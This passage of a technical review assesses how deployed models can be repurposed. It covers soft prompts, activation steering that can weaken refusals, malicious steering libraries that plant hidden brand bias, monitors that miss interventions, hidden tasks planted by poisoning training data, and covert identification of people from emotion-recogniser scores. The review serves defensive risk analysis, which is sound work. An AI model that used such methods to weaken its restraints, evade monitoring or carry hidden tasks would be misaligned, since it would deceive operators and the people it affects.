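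p(next | seen) = Σ p(next | τ, seen) · p(τ | seen),

where τ is a task, here a particular bias, and the sum runs over all the tasks in training. (For coins, where the bias varies continuously, the sum is an integral.) Every task makes its own prediction, and the network weights each one by how probable that task is given what it has seen. A prompt changes those weights. It adds no task to the list.

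For the coins, the weight on bias τ after h heads in n flips is proportional to

τʰ(1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ʰ.

This curve has one peak, at h/n, and more flips make it narrower. A long enough prompt can concentrate nearly all the weight at 0.2, but no prompt can produce two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. In general, prompting can be optimal when the target is a single task that had some probability in training. It may fail when the target is a mixture of tasks or requires behaviour substantially unlike anything in training. However, a network trained only on two coins can keep weight on both if the prompt contains equal numbers of heads and tails, and a very long prompt can make some idealised predictors imitate any computable source.

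The proof applies to ideal predictors reading real tokens, so it does not establish what soft vectors can do. Soft vectors also failed on the mixture in experiments, but these used only two very small networks. Another experiment in the same paper fits the theory badly. The researchers trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, which had no learned tasks to choose from. Six vectors were enough to make it predict both the two-coin mixture and coins of random bias almost as well as the ideal predictor, though its performance fell quickly after 50 flips. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

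A random attention layer may already do something close to the arithmetic needed to predict coin flips, because attention takes weighted averages of its inputs and a predictor mostly needs the share of flips that have come up heads so far. The result doesn't suggest that a soft prompt could teach an untrained network to translate French, but it does mean that soft prompts cannot work only by selecting among trained tasks.

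### New abilities or existing ones

Whether a soft prompt can install a new ability or only bring out an existing one matters a good deal for repurposing. If it can only bring out existing abilities, an operator who knows what a model can do also knows the worst a soft prompt could make it do. The two are easy to tell apart in experiments with coins, but Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what would count as a substantially new ability in a large language model.

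Petrov and colleagues (2024) concluded that soft prompts can elicit skills a model already has but may not teach it tasks that need new attention patterns. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) states informally that, for a soft prompt to work, the model's weights must already contain the circuits that solve the task.

Results for prefix-tuning, a related method that supplies learned vectors at every layer, seem to support this. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using one training example per class. With prefix-tuning, the model identified the emotion in a text 5.6 per cent of the time, against 36.2 per cent with LoRA. On DBpedia, a topic classification test, the scores were 61.3 and 90.1 per cent. The gaps were narrower on a newer model, Qwen2.5-3B, where prefix-tuning scored 21.2 per cent against LoRA's 26.8 on emotion,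 and 82.0 against 89.5 on DBpedia.

Wang and colleagues reject Petrov's explanation, however. In deep models they found that a prefix changes the attention patterns considerably and still performs badly. They blame competition between the prefix and the user's text. The weights that attention assigns must add up to one, so the output at each position becomes

(1 − α) × (output from the text alone) + α × (contribution of the prefix),

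and α depends on how long the prefix is relative to the text. A long prefix crowds out the question, and a long question crowds out the prefix. If they are right, prefix-tuning's poor scores say little about whether the ability was there. The comparison is also a harsh one, with a single example per class, from researchers who were proposing a replacement.

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that soft prompts are powerful. The researchers collected pairs of public models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The training had improved the later model at mathematics, programming or multi-step computer work. Some pairs were used for both mathematics and programming, giving 23 tests in all. The researchers froze the earlier model and trained a soft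 prompt of 256 vectors to make it reproduce correct answers written by the later one. In 22 of the 23 tests, the soft prompt recovered at least 90 per cent of the improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, one frozen model's score rose from 24.9 to 45.65 per cent, slightly above the 44.05 per cent of its retrained counterpart.

Some of these percentages make the results look better than they are. The researchers used the test questions to choose the best version of each prompt, and in one pair reinforcement learning had added only 1.4 points. But choosing the best version wouldn't produce a twenty-point gain.

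A close study of one mathematics model found that the soft prompt mainly made it check its intermediate results. Question marks and words such as "But" and "Check" became more probable, while "So" and "Thus" became less probable. The soft prompt seems to have installed a habit that the model lacked and then applied to skills it already had. Written instructions to check and verify had little effect, closing at most 2.1 per cent of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities, compared with 86.8 per cent for the soft prompt.

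The ability may therefore have been in the model's weights all along, even though it was almost unavailable to anyone typing instructions. An operator who tests a model only with written prompts could seriously underestimate what it can do for someone who can supply input vectors.

Results with robots are more mixed. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts for a frozen model that turns images and instructions into movements. When the soft prompt was placed only before the input, the robot succeeded in 1.7 per cent of attempts. When it also reached the module that produces the movements, it matched or beat LoRA on two tasks that the robot could barely do before. On a third task, which the robot already did competently, the soft prompt overrode the good behaviour, whereas LoRA improved it.

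On balance, the evidence suggests that soft prompts bring out a model's existing abilities rather than adding new ones, if we count abilities that no one has managed to elicit with a text prompt as existing. None of the experiments on trained language models shows a soft prompt producing a skill that was clearly missing from the weights.

### Why a text-only service blocks this route

Users cannot type a soft prompt into a chat window. Someone could train one on a private copy of a public model, but they would have to convert it into real tokens before using it on a text-only service.

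The obvious way to translate a soft prompt into text is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest, a method *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) sets out formally. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) reports that this badly degrades a well-trained soft prompt. The recent work on reinforcement learning suggests why. Across six models, between 84 and 100 per cent of the trained vectors were still nearest to the token they started from, although in five of the models they had moved far away from it. Translating them therefore mostly recovers the starting text. This is also a problem for an operator who does accept vectors and hopes to understand them from the logs.

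Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Steerable by Design*. They built a language model with a separate control channel that steers its replies towards a chosen concept, then tried to cancel the steering by adding four soft vectors to the user's request. The model represents each token with 15 vectors, one at the input and 14 that enter deeper layers. The researchers varied how many of these the attacker could set and measured how much of the steering survived.

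| What the attacker could set | Steering that survived |
|---|---|
| All 15 vectors freely | 29% |
| Only the input vector freely | 77% |
| Blends of real tokens | 90% |
| Real tokens, taken from those blends | 99% |

Replacing the blends with real tokens removed the attack's remaining effect, but that effect was already small, since the blends had cancelled only a tenth of the steering. The test also covered just 20 concepts, on a model that Castillo and colleagues had designed to resist interference.

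Plain text worked very well on ordinary models. The same researchers steered two open models with a written instruction, then had another language model search for wording that would undo the steering. With that wording, only 26 per cent of the steering survived on Qwen2.5-3B and 19 per cent on SmolLM3-3B, compared with 45 and 34 per cent with free soft vectors. The comparison favours text because the search for wording used the same requests as the final scoring, whereas the soft vectors had to work on new ones. Still, a text-only interface blocks soft prompts but not everything a person might want to use them for.

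Better translation of learned vectors into words may also be possible. *Your Model Already Knows* reports turning them into prompts that outperform those found by searching for words directly. This method requires training the vectors first, so it helps only someone with full access to a suitable model.

Even if a service accepted vectors as input, a soft prompt made for a different model might not work on it. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, found that soft prompts rarely transfer between independently trained language models but do transfer between fine-tuned variants of the same model. A soft prompt made for a public model may therefore still work on a business's fine-tuned version. However, anyone with the public model can run the soft prompt on their own hardware, so they would gain from the service only its computing power or whatever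 the fine-tuning had added.

### Images and audio as a way in

Many language models now accept pictures, which weakens the protection that comes from limiting users to text input. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a component called a projector converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside word embeddings. The converted vectors need not match any word, so someone who chooses the pixels has some control over inputs that a text-only service would not let them supply.

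The program that more than doubled LLaVA's accuracy on satellite photographs was a learned pattern in the input image. Because the pattern is part of an ordinary image, someone who trained it on a private copy of the model could upload it to any service that runs the same model and accepts pictures.

An image gives only indirect control over the input vectors, since it can produce only vectors that the encoder and projector can output. This control also seems specific to each model. Gupta and colleagues argue that image inputs behave like vector inputs rather than text, which would explain why earlier researchers could not transfer image-based attacks between models of this design. They found that different projectors represent the same images very differently. They did not test models that process text and images together from the start.

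The lack of a vector interface therefore protects a service much less if it runs a public model and accepts pictures. If the weights are secret, the user has to rely on transfer or on searching through queries, and neither has worked well in these tests. Models that accept recordings also turn sound into vectors, so audio could be used in the same way, but these experiments did not try it.

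## Experiments that change a model's internal activations

Activation steering adds a vector to a language model's activations, whereas a soft prompt changes the model's input. Steering needs little or no training, since the usual steering vector is computed by simple averaging.

### Computing and adding a steering vector

The standard recipe, contrastive activation addition, begins with two sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as flattering and candid answers to the same questions. The experimenter runs both sets through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

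v = (average with the behaviour) − (average without it).

When the model later handles a new request, the software replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. The later layers process h′ as they would any other activation.

Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, is a list of 4,096 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the first number measures how enthusiastic a text is and the second how formal it is. Two enthusiastic examples have activations (4, 2) and (6, 4), which average (5, 3). Two flat ones have (1, 1) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 1). Adding α times this vector to a new request's activation of (2, 1) gives (5, 2) when α is 1, which makes it as enthusiastic as the average enthusiastic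 example. When α is 5, the result is (17, 6), which is far outside the range of the examples, and the later layers may not turn it into sensible text.

The vector also raises formality, an unintended effect, because the enthusiastic examples happened to be more formal. Real examples differ in many such ways, and averaging removes only the differences that cancel out.

### Steering towards fifty behaviours

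Steering works better for some behaviours than for others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five instructions that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for something neutral, paired every instruction with 20 questions, and computed a steering vector at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored, from 0 to 100, how strongly the behaviour appeared in the steered answers and in answers Llama gave when a written prompt asked for the behaviour.

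| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Formatting, the remaining kind, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing well and capital letters badly.

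Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but does not supply facts. A "Marie Curie" vector, for example, may alter the tone of an answer without adding facts about her life. I find this plausible, but some of their results do not fit it. In a separate experiment on steering strength, they report that stock characters and formatting reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower. They also steered at only one layer, which may have suited some behaviours better than others.

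The steered answers were often poor. On average, they scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for prompted answers, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88. As the researchers increased α, the target behaviour grew stronger and then faded, while relevance and coherence kept falling.

Hallucination, meaning invented facts, showed one of the largest gains, more than 60 points above prompting. Bas and Novak treat this as a sign that an attacker could easily bring out dangerous behaviour. But a model that has lost much of its coherence will probably invent facts whatever the vector was meant to do, so some of the gain may come from that loss of coherence.

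### Why some vectors fail

Even a steering vector that works on average can leave the answer to a particular question unchanged or push it in the wrong direction. Braun (2025) looked for the causes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat.

Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions. In the two-number example, subtracting each flat text's numbers from those of its enthusiastic partner gives (3, 1) both times, so the average equals both differences. Two pairs with differences of (3, 4) and (3, −2) would have the same average, but neither pair would differ in that direction. Braun measured how closely the differences aligned by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they all point the same way.

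Steering was also more reliable when the two sets of examples overlapped less along the steering vector. Bas and Novak found no relation between the separation of their examples and steering success (a correlation of −0.045), but they measured separation by the size of the gap, which doesn't determine how much the sets overlap. With a gap of 3 between their averages, two sets don't overlap if each stays within 1 of its average, but they overlap heavily if each scatters by 10.

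Braun's explanation is that many behaviours don't correspond to a straight line through the model's activations, so no single vector represents them well. Rewording the training prompts did not solve the problem. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

This unreliability only partly protects operators, because someone preparing a vector can compute both of Braun's measures from the training examples and discard the behaviours that look unpromising.

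### Ability lost as steering grows stronger

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much steering can change a model's behaviour before the model gets worse at other things. Raj tested seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 combinations. For each one, Raj looked for the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three general tests by more than a set amount, then tested that same strength on new questions.

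| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable strength | Combinations that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

To pass, a combination had to keep its effect on behaviour and stay within the allowance. Most combinations that failed at the strictest level did not meet the allowance requirement. Some of these failures may be due to small samples, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within one point, which is hard to show with 1,500 questions or fewer per test.

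Steering had a real but moderate effect on behaviour. On average, it raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for random vectors of the same length.

Models that passed the three tests could still lose other abilities. At the steering strengths chosen for the three-point allowance, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. That test had only 64 questions, however, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and stronger steering went with larger losses.

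Most of these measurements used two-choice questions, and the effects carried over unevenly to free writing. On a scale from 0 to 4, flattery scored 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when steered down but did not rise when steered up. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether it was steered up or down, which supports the suspicion that some of the increase Bas and Novak found came from damage to the model.

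### How steering relates to prompting

Genewein and colleagues treated a prompt as evidence that changes how much weight a network gives to each task it has learned. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extend the idea to steering. In their account, examples in a prompt add evidence for a behaviour, while a steering vector changes the model's starting belief in it. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the behaviour, then

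log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γN^(1−s).

In this formula, b is the starting belief, α is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants a and γ describe how strongly the model responds to steering and to examples, respectively, and s makes each further example count for less. The researchers fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions about whether it would make certain statements, such as those typical of a psychopath. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

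Because the terms add, steering can replace examples. The formula also predicts sudden changes in p. If the left-hand side starts at −4, p is about 2 per cent. Raising the left-hand side in three steps of 2 brings p to 12, 50 and then 88 per cent. A component that contributed only the first step might look harmless in testing, but a few examples in a user's prompt could then raise p sharply. The formula holds only for moderate steering strengths, because very large vectors push activations into regions where the pattern fails.

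However, prompts do not act like one constant vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's activations with and without a written instruction and found that the instruction changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a steering method that adjusts its strength for each token. On a test of formatting instructions, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, complied 11.4 per cent of the time without being given the instruction. A fixed vector trained for one layer raised this only to 13.4 per cent. The token-by-token method reached 66.1 per cent at one layer and 71.9 per cent at all layers, and writing the instruction in the prompt reached 85.7 per cent. For several kinds of instruction, steering along a single direction could not reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations.

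Prompting also affects later text without anyone intervening again, and steering can do the same. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, begin with a single attention head, which averages contributions from the tokens so far. If token j has weight a_j and contribution c_j, the output is

Σ a_j c_j / Σ a_j.

An extra prompt token p adds a_p c_p to the top and a_p to the bottom. The output is exactly the same if, instead, an existing token t receives the weight a_t + a_p and the contribution

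(a_t c_t + a_p c_p) / (a_t + a_p).

Zhu and Zhu prove that adding a suitable vector to token t can achieve this, if the amount of attention the token attracts can be changed without changing what it contributes. The proof covers one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed, so it does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent across a whole model.

In experiments on four models and five tasks, steering only the last token of the request often achieved much of the effect of steering the whole answer, and it reduced the models' abilities less. It could even change the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. A monitor that sampled activations halfway through an answer might therefore miss an intervention that ended before the answer began.

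Prompting is still hard to beat for getting what one wants from a model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, measuring how strongly each made the model express a target concept and how it affected language, ability and safety. No activation method produced stronger expression of the concept than the study's prompts without larger side effects overall. Some results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2, show the trade-off.

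| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Token-by-token steering at all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Heyman and Vandeputte developed the token-by-token method and report that it beats prompting on a benchmark that combines concept, relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues confirm that it expresses concepts more strongly, but their wider set of measurements captures more of its side effects. Their overall comparison gives eleven side effects equal weight, so someone who cared only about the target concept could reasonably prefer steering.

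### Shifting a model among behaviours it already has

Successful steering in these experiments changed a model's manner or inclination, for example by making it flatter more, refuse less or answer in a different format. None of the experiments shows steering giving a model a new task, as a learned border did when it made an image classifier count squares. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that steering cannot change a model's belief in a concept that the model does not represent at all. This is one of several explanations they offer for why their vectors had no clear effect on one model.

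Another experiment in the same paper comes closest to testing a new task. The model had to classify the sentiment of financial news with the labels swapped. Steering and examples again combined as the formula predicts. But the model could already judge the sentiment of a sentence, so it only had to learn which label now went with each sentiment.

Part of the reason may be that a steering vector contains so few numbers. A vector for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has as many numbers as a single position in a soft prompt, and computing it by averaging does not optimise those numbers for a task. The soft prompts that recovered most of the gains from reinforcement learning had 256 positions and were trained on correct answers. Steering methods that train a vector at every layer come closer to this, but nobody in these studies tried using them to give a model an unrelated task. The limit may therefore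 come from the simple method rather than from changing activations in general.

For an operator, the more realistic danger is that steering weakens a restraint. A model that refuses to help with something may still have the ability in its weights, and refusal is the kind of behaviour that steering can shift. Bas and Novak claim that simple arithmetic on activations can bypass safety training, but their experiments scored how strongly answers displayed traits and did not test whether the model gave competent help with forbidden requests. Raj reduced refusal modestly while limiting how much ability the model lost, which is a reason for caution about the claim.

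### Who can steer a deployed model

An ordinary customer of a hosted service cannot change the model's internal activations. Most of these customers lose little, because written prompts usually work better than simple steering, except where the provider has trained the model to refuse the prompt.

Anyone who runs a model, or has an interface that allows changes to its activations, can steer it. A company that hosts a model for other businesses could steer it, and those businesses would be unable to inspect the activations. Anyone with a downloaded copy can also steer it, though a person who steers a private copy has no operator to deceive.

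The remaining route is through a supplier who deceives the operator. Many operators install software or ready-made steering vectors written by others, and a component that can steer a model for a legitimate purpose can also steer it for an illegitimate one. Checking that the model's weights are unchanged would not detect this, because steering doesn't change them.

### An audit of eight steering libraries

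*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight open-source packages for creating, loading or applying steering vectors and found three weaknesses.

| Weakness | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| No integrity checks | None of the eight used digital signatures or file fingerprints to show who made a component or whether someone had altered it. |
| Excessive privileges | All eight let a component read and change activations at any layer, seven gave it access to files, and four could run code hidden in a component as it loaded. |
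| No monitoring while running | None kept a record of what a component did or raised an alarm over unusual activations. |

The audit found these weaknesses in the software, but it did not look for malicious components already in circulation. The second weakness is partly by design, because researchers want such a package to give them access to every layer. It becomes serious when an operator installs a component from an unknown source in a live service.

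To show the risk, Yan and colleagues built a component that strengthened a model's refusals, as advertised, but also made the model favour a chosen brand when answering neutral shopping questions. An operator who tested only the refusals would have missed the brand bias.

Their proposed defence suppresses unusual changes to the activations while the model runs and corrects how the activations develop from layer to layer. It does not require retraining the model or keeping a list of known bad components. They state that it cut the attack's success by 80 per cent in the configuration they evaluated, but they do not describe the tests behind the figure, so it is unclear how often the defence would disrupt a legitimate steering component, or whether a supplier who knew about the defence could avoid it.

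Signatures and restricted privileges seem a better starting point because they don't depend on recognising a malicious vector. But a signature can prove only where a component came from, and a dishonest supplier can sign a malicious one. Rules for third-party components have to address that separately.

### Training models to report steering

A model might also be able to detect changes to its activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to detect whether a vector had been added and identify the concept it represented. They trained the models on vectors for 500 concepts, along with requests that had no added vector, requests with random noise, and questions that suggested the wrong concept. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

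The training raised the detection rate of the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, from 7.9 to 95.5 per cent of the injected vectors, and the trained model named the concept in 71.2 per cent of cases. None of the seven models raised a false alarm in the main test, but the two weakest detected only 50.0 and 43.3 per cent of the vectors.

Detection depended on the vectors' strength and direction. Gemma 2 9B detected almost none at low strength, but more than 90 per cent once the strength reached 2. Among vectors computed by other methods, it detected between 64 and 96 per cent of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the vectors in its training, but fewer than 10 per cent of those that pointed elsewhere, even though they were just as long. The researchers did not test whether the undetected vectors would have steered the model effectively, so their usefulness to an attacker is unclear.

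Detecting a steering vector did not help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training than before. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. The rates rose partly because strong steering made the untrained models produce gibberish, while the trained models stayed fluent and stated the wrong answer clearly.

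Fonseca Rivera and Africa traced how Gemma detected injected vectors. Its later layers gradually turned different vectors towards one shared direction, which the model used to produce its report. This process did not subtract the injected vector, so the vector still affected the rest of the answer.

The training also made the models worse in other ways. Gemma's score fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent on a general knowledge test and from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent on school mathematics. Applying only 90 per cent of the weight change kept detection intact and raised these scores to 58.0 and 33.2 per cent. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1 per cent of harmful requests before the training and 23 per cent after it.

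An operator could use such a model to detect steering, but not to serve customers. The operator could test a new component on a separate trained copy before installing it. If the component was supposed to steer the model, detecting steering would not indicate a problem, so the operator would have to rely on the concept the model named. Even the best model named the wrong concept or none at all in more than a quarter of cases. A component that acts only on certain requests would also go undetected unless the test included such a request.

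To monitor the live model continuously, the copy would have to receive the same requests and injected vectors, which would take extra computation. The tests produced no false alarms, but each included only 125 requests without an injection. Even five such tests with no false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 false alarms per million requests. When the researchers varied where in the request they injected the vector, Gemma's false-alarm rate was between 4 and 6 per cent.

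An operator who runs the model can check more directly by recording each layer's activations immediately before and after any added component acts and comparing them. A difference shows that something changed the activations, whatever the direction of the change and whether or not the model's output can identify it. The recording software must run where the component cannot alter it, and none of the eight audited libraries provides that separation.

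## Experiments that draw a second task from ordinary-looking traffic

An operator can look for a noisy border, but some methods leave no such trace because the user sends the kind of data the service expects and gets a correct answer to the intended question. The user also gets a second answer, either from details of the output that most customers ignore or from a task that someone planted in the model before deployment.

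### What scores reveal besides the label

Song and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* that a network trained only to judge gender from faces also learns to recognise race and identity. They called this overlearning, and concluded that for some tasks censoring the unwanted attributes cannot prevent it. They found the extra information in the model's internal representations, which customers rarely see. But a model computes its scores from those representations, so some of the information can reach the scores too.

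A dishonest builder can also train a second task into a model on purpose. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021) describes classifiers that perform their stated task while secretly encoding a sensitive attribute in their outputs. In that case the user is the one deceived, because she runs the classifier on her own data and sends the server only its outputs.

To illustrate the leak with invented numbers, suppose an emotion recogniser returns a probability for each of four emotions, and someone has one labelled photograph of Anna and one of Ben.

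| Photograph | Happy | Surprised | Neutral | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Unknown person | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The label is "happy" all three times. The distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The unknown photograph is 0.05 from Anna's and 0.25 from Ben's, so the best guess is Anna.

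A change of expression can easily make the guess wrong. If Anna looks sad in her next photograph and scores (0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.70), the distance is 0.95 to her own reference picture and 0.83 to Ben's, so the method picks Ben. The scores mostly describe the expression, as they should, and depend less on whose face it is.

### Identifying people with an emotion recogniser

In *SnatchML*, Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) used this comparison on real networks. The method needs no training and only one labelled example for each possible answer. They compared logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities) when they had query-only access, and features (the activations at a chosen layer) when they had access to the model's internals.

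They considered two kinds of attacker, a customer exploiting somebody else's service and an organisation that installs an approved emotion recogniser on its cameras but secretly uses it to track people. In the second case, the operator repurposes the model and deceives the supplier or the regulator.

The researchers trained four networks to recognise six emotions, then used them to identify 40 people whom the networks had never seen. Two of the networks ranked the correct person first more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. This result should be treated with some caution because the paper's defence experiments start from lower accuracies for the same networks and task, at 23 and 32 per cent using scores and 48 and 56 per cent using features.

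Other pairs of tasks gave very mixed results.

| Intended task | Second task | Accuracy from scores | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group from a face | Gender | 55–61% | 50% |
| Age group from a face | Ethnicity, five groups | 32–38% | 20% |
| Pneumonia from a chest X-ray | Viral or bacterial infection | 76–78% (best network) | 50% |
| Heart rhythm from an electrical trace | Identity, 90 people | 30% (one network) | about 1% |
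| Objects in ImageNet photographs | Identity, 40 people | 73–87% | 2.5% |
| Objects in ImageNet photographs | Handwritten digits | 85–91% | 10% |

The related tasks at the top of the table are harder to detect by monitoring outputs than the "ostrich" trick. The photograph is the kind the service is meant to process, the label is correct, and the user works out the second answer outside the service, so checking each output against its input would find nothing. Digits sent to an object classifier would be easier to notice because they would look out of place.

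The experiments assume generous access, though. Ghorbel and colleagues tested only models they had deployed themselves on Amazon's SageMaker platform, and they read the complete list of logits. When they kept only the highest scores from an ImageNet network, accuracy rose with the number kept and levelled off at around 100 of the 1,000, so it would be lower on a service that returns only five.

### How much the trained model contributes

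Surprisingly, ImageNet networks, which were trained to name objects, identified faces better than networks trained on faces. Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that a network may not need any relevant knowledge to do this. A large network tends to keep similar inputs close together as it processes them, even when its weights are random, so two photographs of the same person get similar scores.

Their own test supports this. A small network with random weights identified people in the emotion collection from its scores 47 per cent of the time. (The weights are described as random in the caption and text but labelled "trained" in the column headings.) The best emotion-trained network reached a little over 40 per cent on much the same task, so training on emotions apparently added nothing. Training did matter for handwritten digits, where the random network reached only 30 per cent from scores.

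The claim that the attacker is stealing something is weaker if a random network does as well, because the attacker could run one on their own computer. Comparing the photographs pixel by pixel might also work, but the paper doesn't test this. The near-perfect results on nine celebrities and 47 computer-generated faces are no more informative, because networks trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles also scored 99 or 100 per cent on them.

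The scores do leak information, and someone with several labelled examples per class could extract more of it with the rule from *You Only Reprogram Once*. The privacy concern therefore remains even where the evidence that computing is being stolen is weak. An organisation with permission to run only an emotion recogniser could still learn who is in front of the camera.

### Two attempts to remove the extra information

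Ghorbel and colleagues reasoned that a smaller network has less capacity for information its task doesn't require, so they cut one network to a tenth of its width. Emotion accuracy fell only from 93.7 to 93.5 per cent, while identification from scores fell from 23.2 to 14.4 per cent. Identification from features was still 35.9 per cent. Results hardly changed for a network that was already compact.

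Their other defence, meta-unlearning, alternates between training steps that improve the intended task and steps that worsen a named second task. It did badly. For example, one network's emotion accuracy fell from 94 to 67 per cent, while identification by comparing scores rose from 29 to 33 per cent. It did work against a separate neural network trained to identify people from the model, whose accuracy fell from 84 to 12 per cent, so an owner who tested only against that attacker would have thought the problem solved. The owner also has to guess the second task in advance.

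### A newer model and ten million queries

The largest networks in the SnatchML experiments are small by current standards. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, tried a related idea on a publicly available vision transformer that classifies images as safe or unsafe. Using only the model's scores, they searched for an overlay that would push photographs of one group towards "safe" and those of another towards "unsafe". They kept the overlays that worked best, then combined and varied them.

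Three searches produced overlays that distinguished Black from white faces with 73, 84 and 86 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was only about 65 per cent for gender and for age above or below 25, where guessing gives 50. The overlays alter brightness and colour, so the ethnicity result may be due in large part to skin tone rather than to anything subtle the model had learned.

This is some confirmation that a newer model's scores carry demographic information, but the traffic was far from ordinary. Each search ran for up to 400 rounds and tested 32 overlays on 800 photographs in each round, which comes to up to roughly ten million queries. At Clarifai's 2020 prices, that many queries would cost about $10,000. The finished overlay also has to go on every later photograph, where a stateful monitor could find it.

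Cerreta and Costa conclude that nobody can currently counter such attackers effectively. But they ran the search on their own computer and never tried it against a monitor. They concede that query limits would plausibly make the search much harder.

### Planting a second task through training data

In model hijacking, unlike in the experiments described so far, the attacker tampers with the model's training, adding examples so that the model learns a hidden task as well as its intended one. In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) write that the attacker may want free computing, or may want the model's owner to take the blame for an illegal or unethical service. The hijacked model has to stay accurate on its intended task, and the added examples have to resemble the rest of the training data.

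*Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to models that write text. The user sends an ordinary, unaltered sentence to a hijacked translation model, and the wording of the translation also encodes the answer to a classification question.

| Intended task | Hidden task | Intended task, clean → hijacked | Hidden task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting CIFAR-10 photographs | Reading digits | 89.7 → 89.2% | 99% |
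| Judging attributes of faces | Reading digits | 80.4 → 81.6% | 99.5% |
| English–German translation | Mood of film reviews | 28.5 → 28.2 | 84.6% |
| English–German translation | Topic of news stories | 28.5 → 29.0 | 93.3% |
| Continuing a text | Mood of film reviews | 12.7 → 14.1 | 67.5% |

The translation figures are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation. The text-continuation figures are perplexities, where lower is better. Models trained only for the hidden text tasks scored about 94 per cent on film reviews and about 95 per cent on news.

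Harder hidden tasks lose more accuracy. Salem and colleagues hid a face task in a CIFAR-10 classifier and a CIFAR-10 task in a face classifier. Accuracy on the hidden task was about 57 per cent for one pairing and 74 per cent for the other, but the paper contradicts itself on which figure belongs to which. Their method also needs a workaround when the hidden task has more classes than the intended one, and this brought accuracy below 30 per cent.

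Testing the hijacked model on its intended task would not reveal the attack, because the model still answers ordinary customers normally. Monitoring the hidden traffic is more promising for images than for text. The attacker has to disguise each hijacking image as an ordinary one, and the model's label will usually not match what the image appears to show. In the translation attack, the input needs no disguise and the output is a usable translation.

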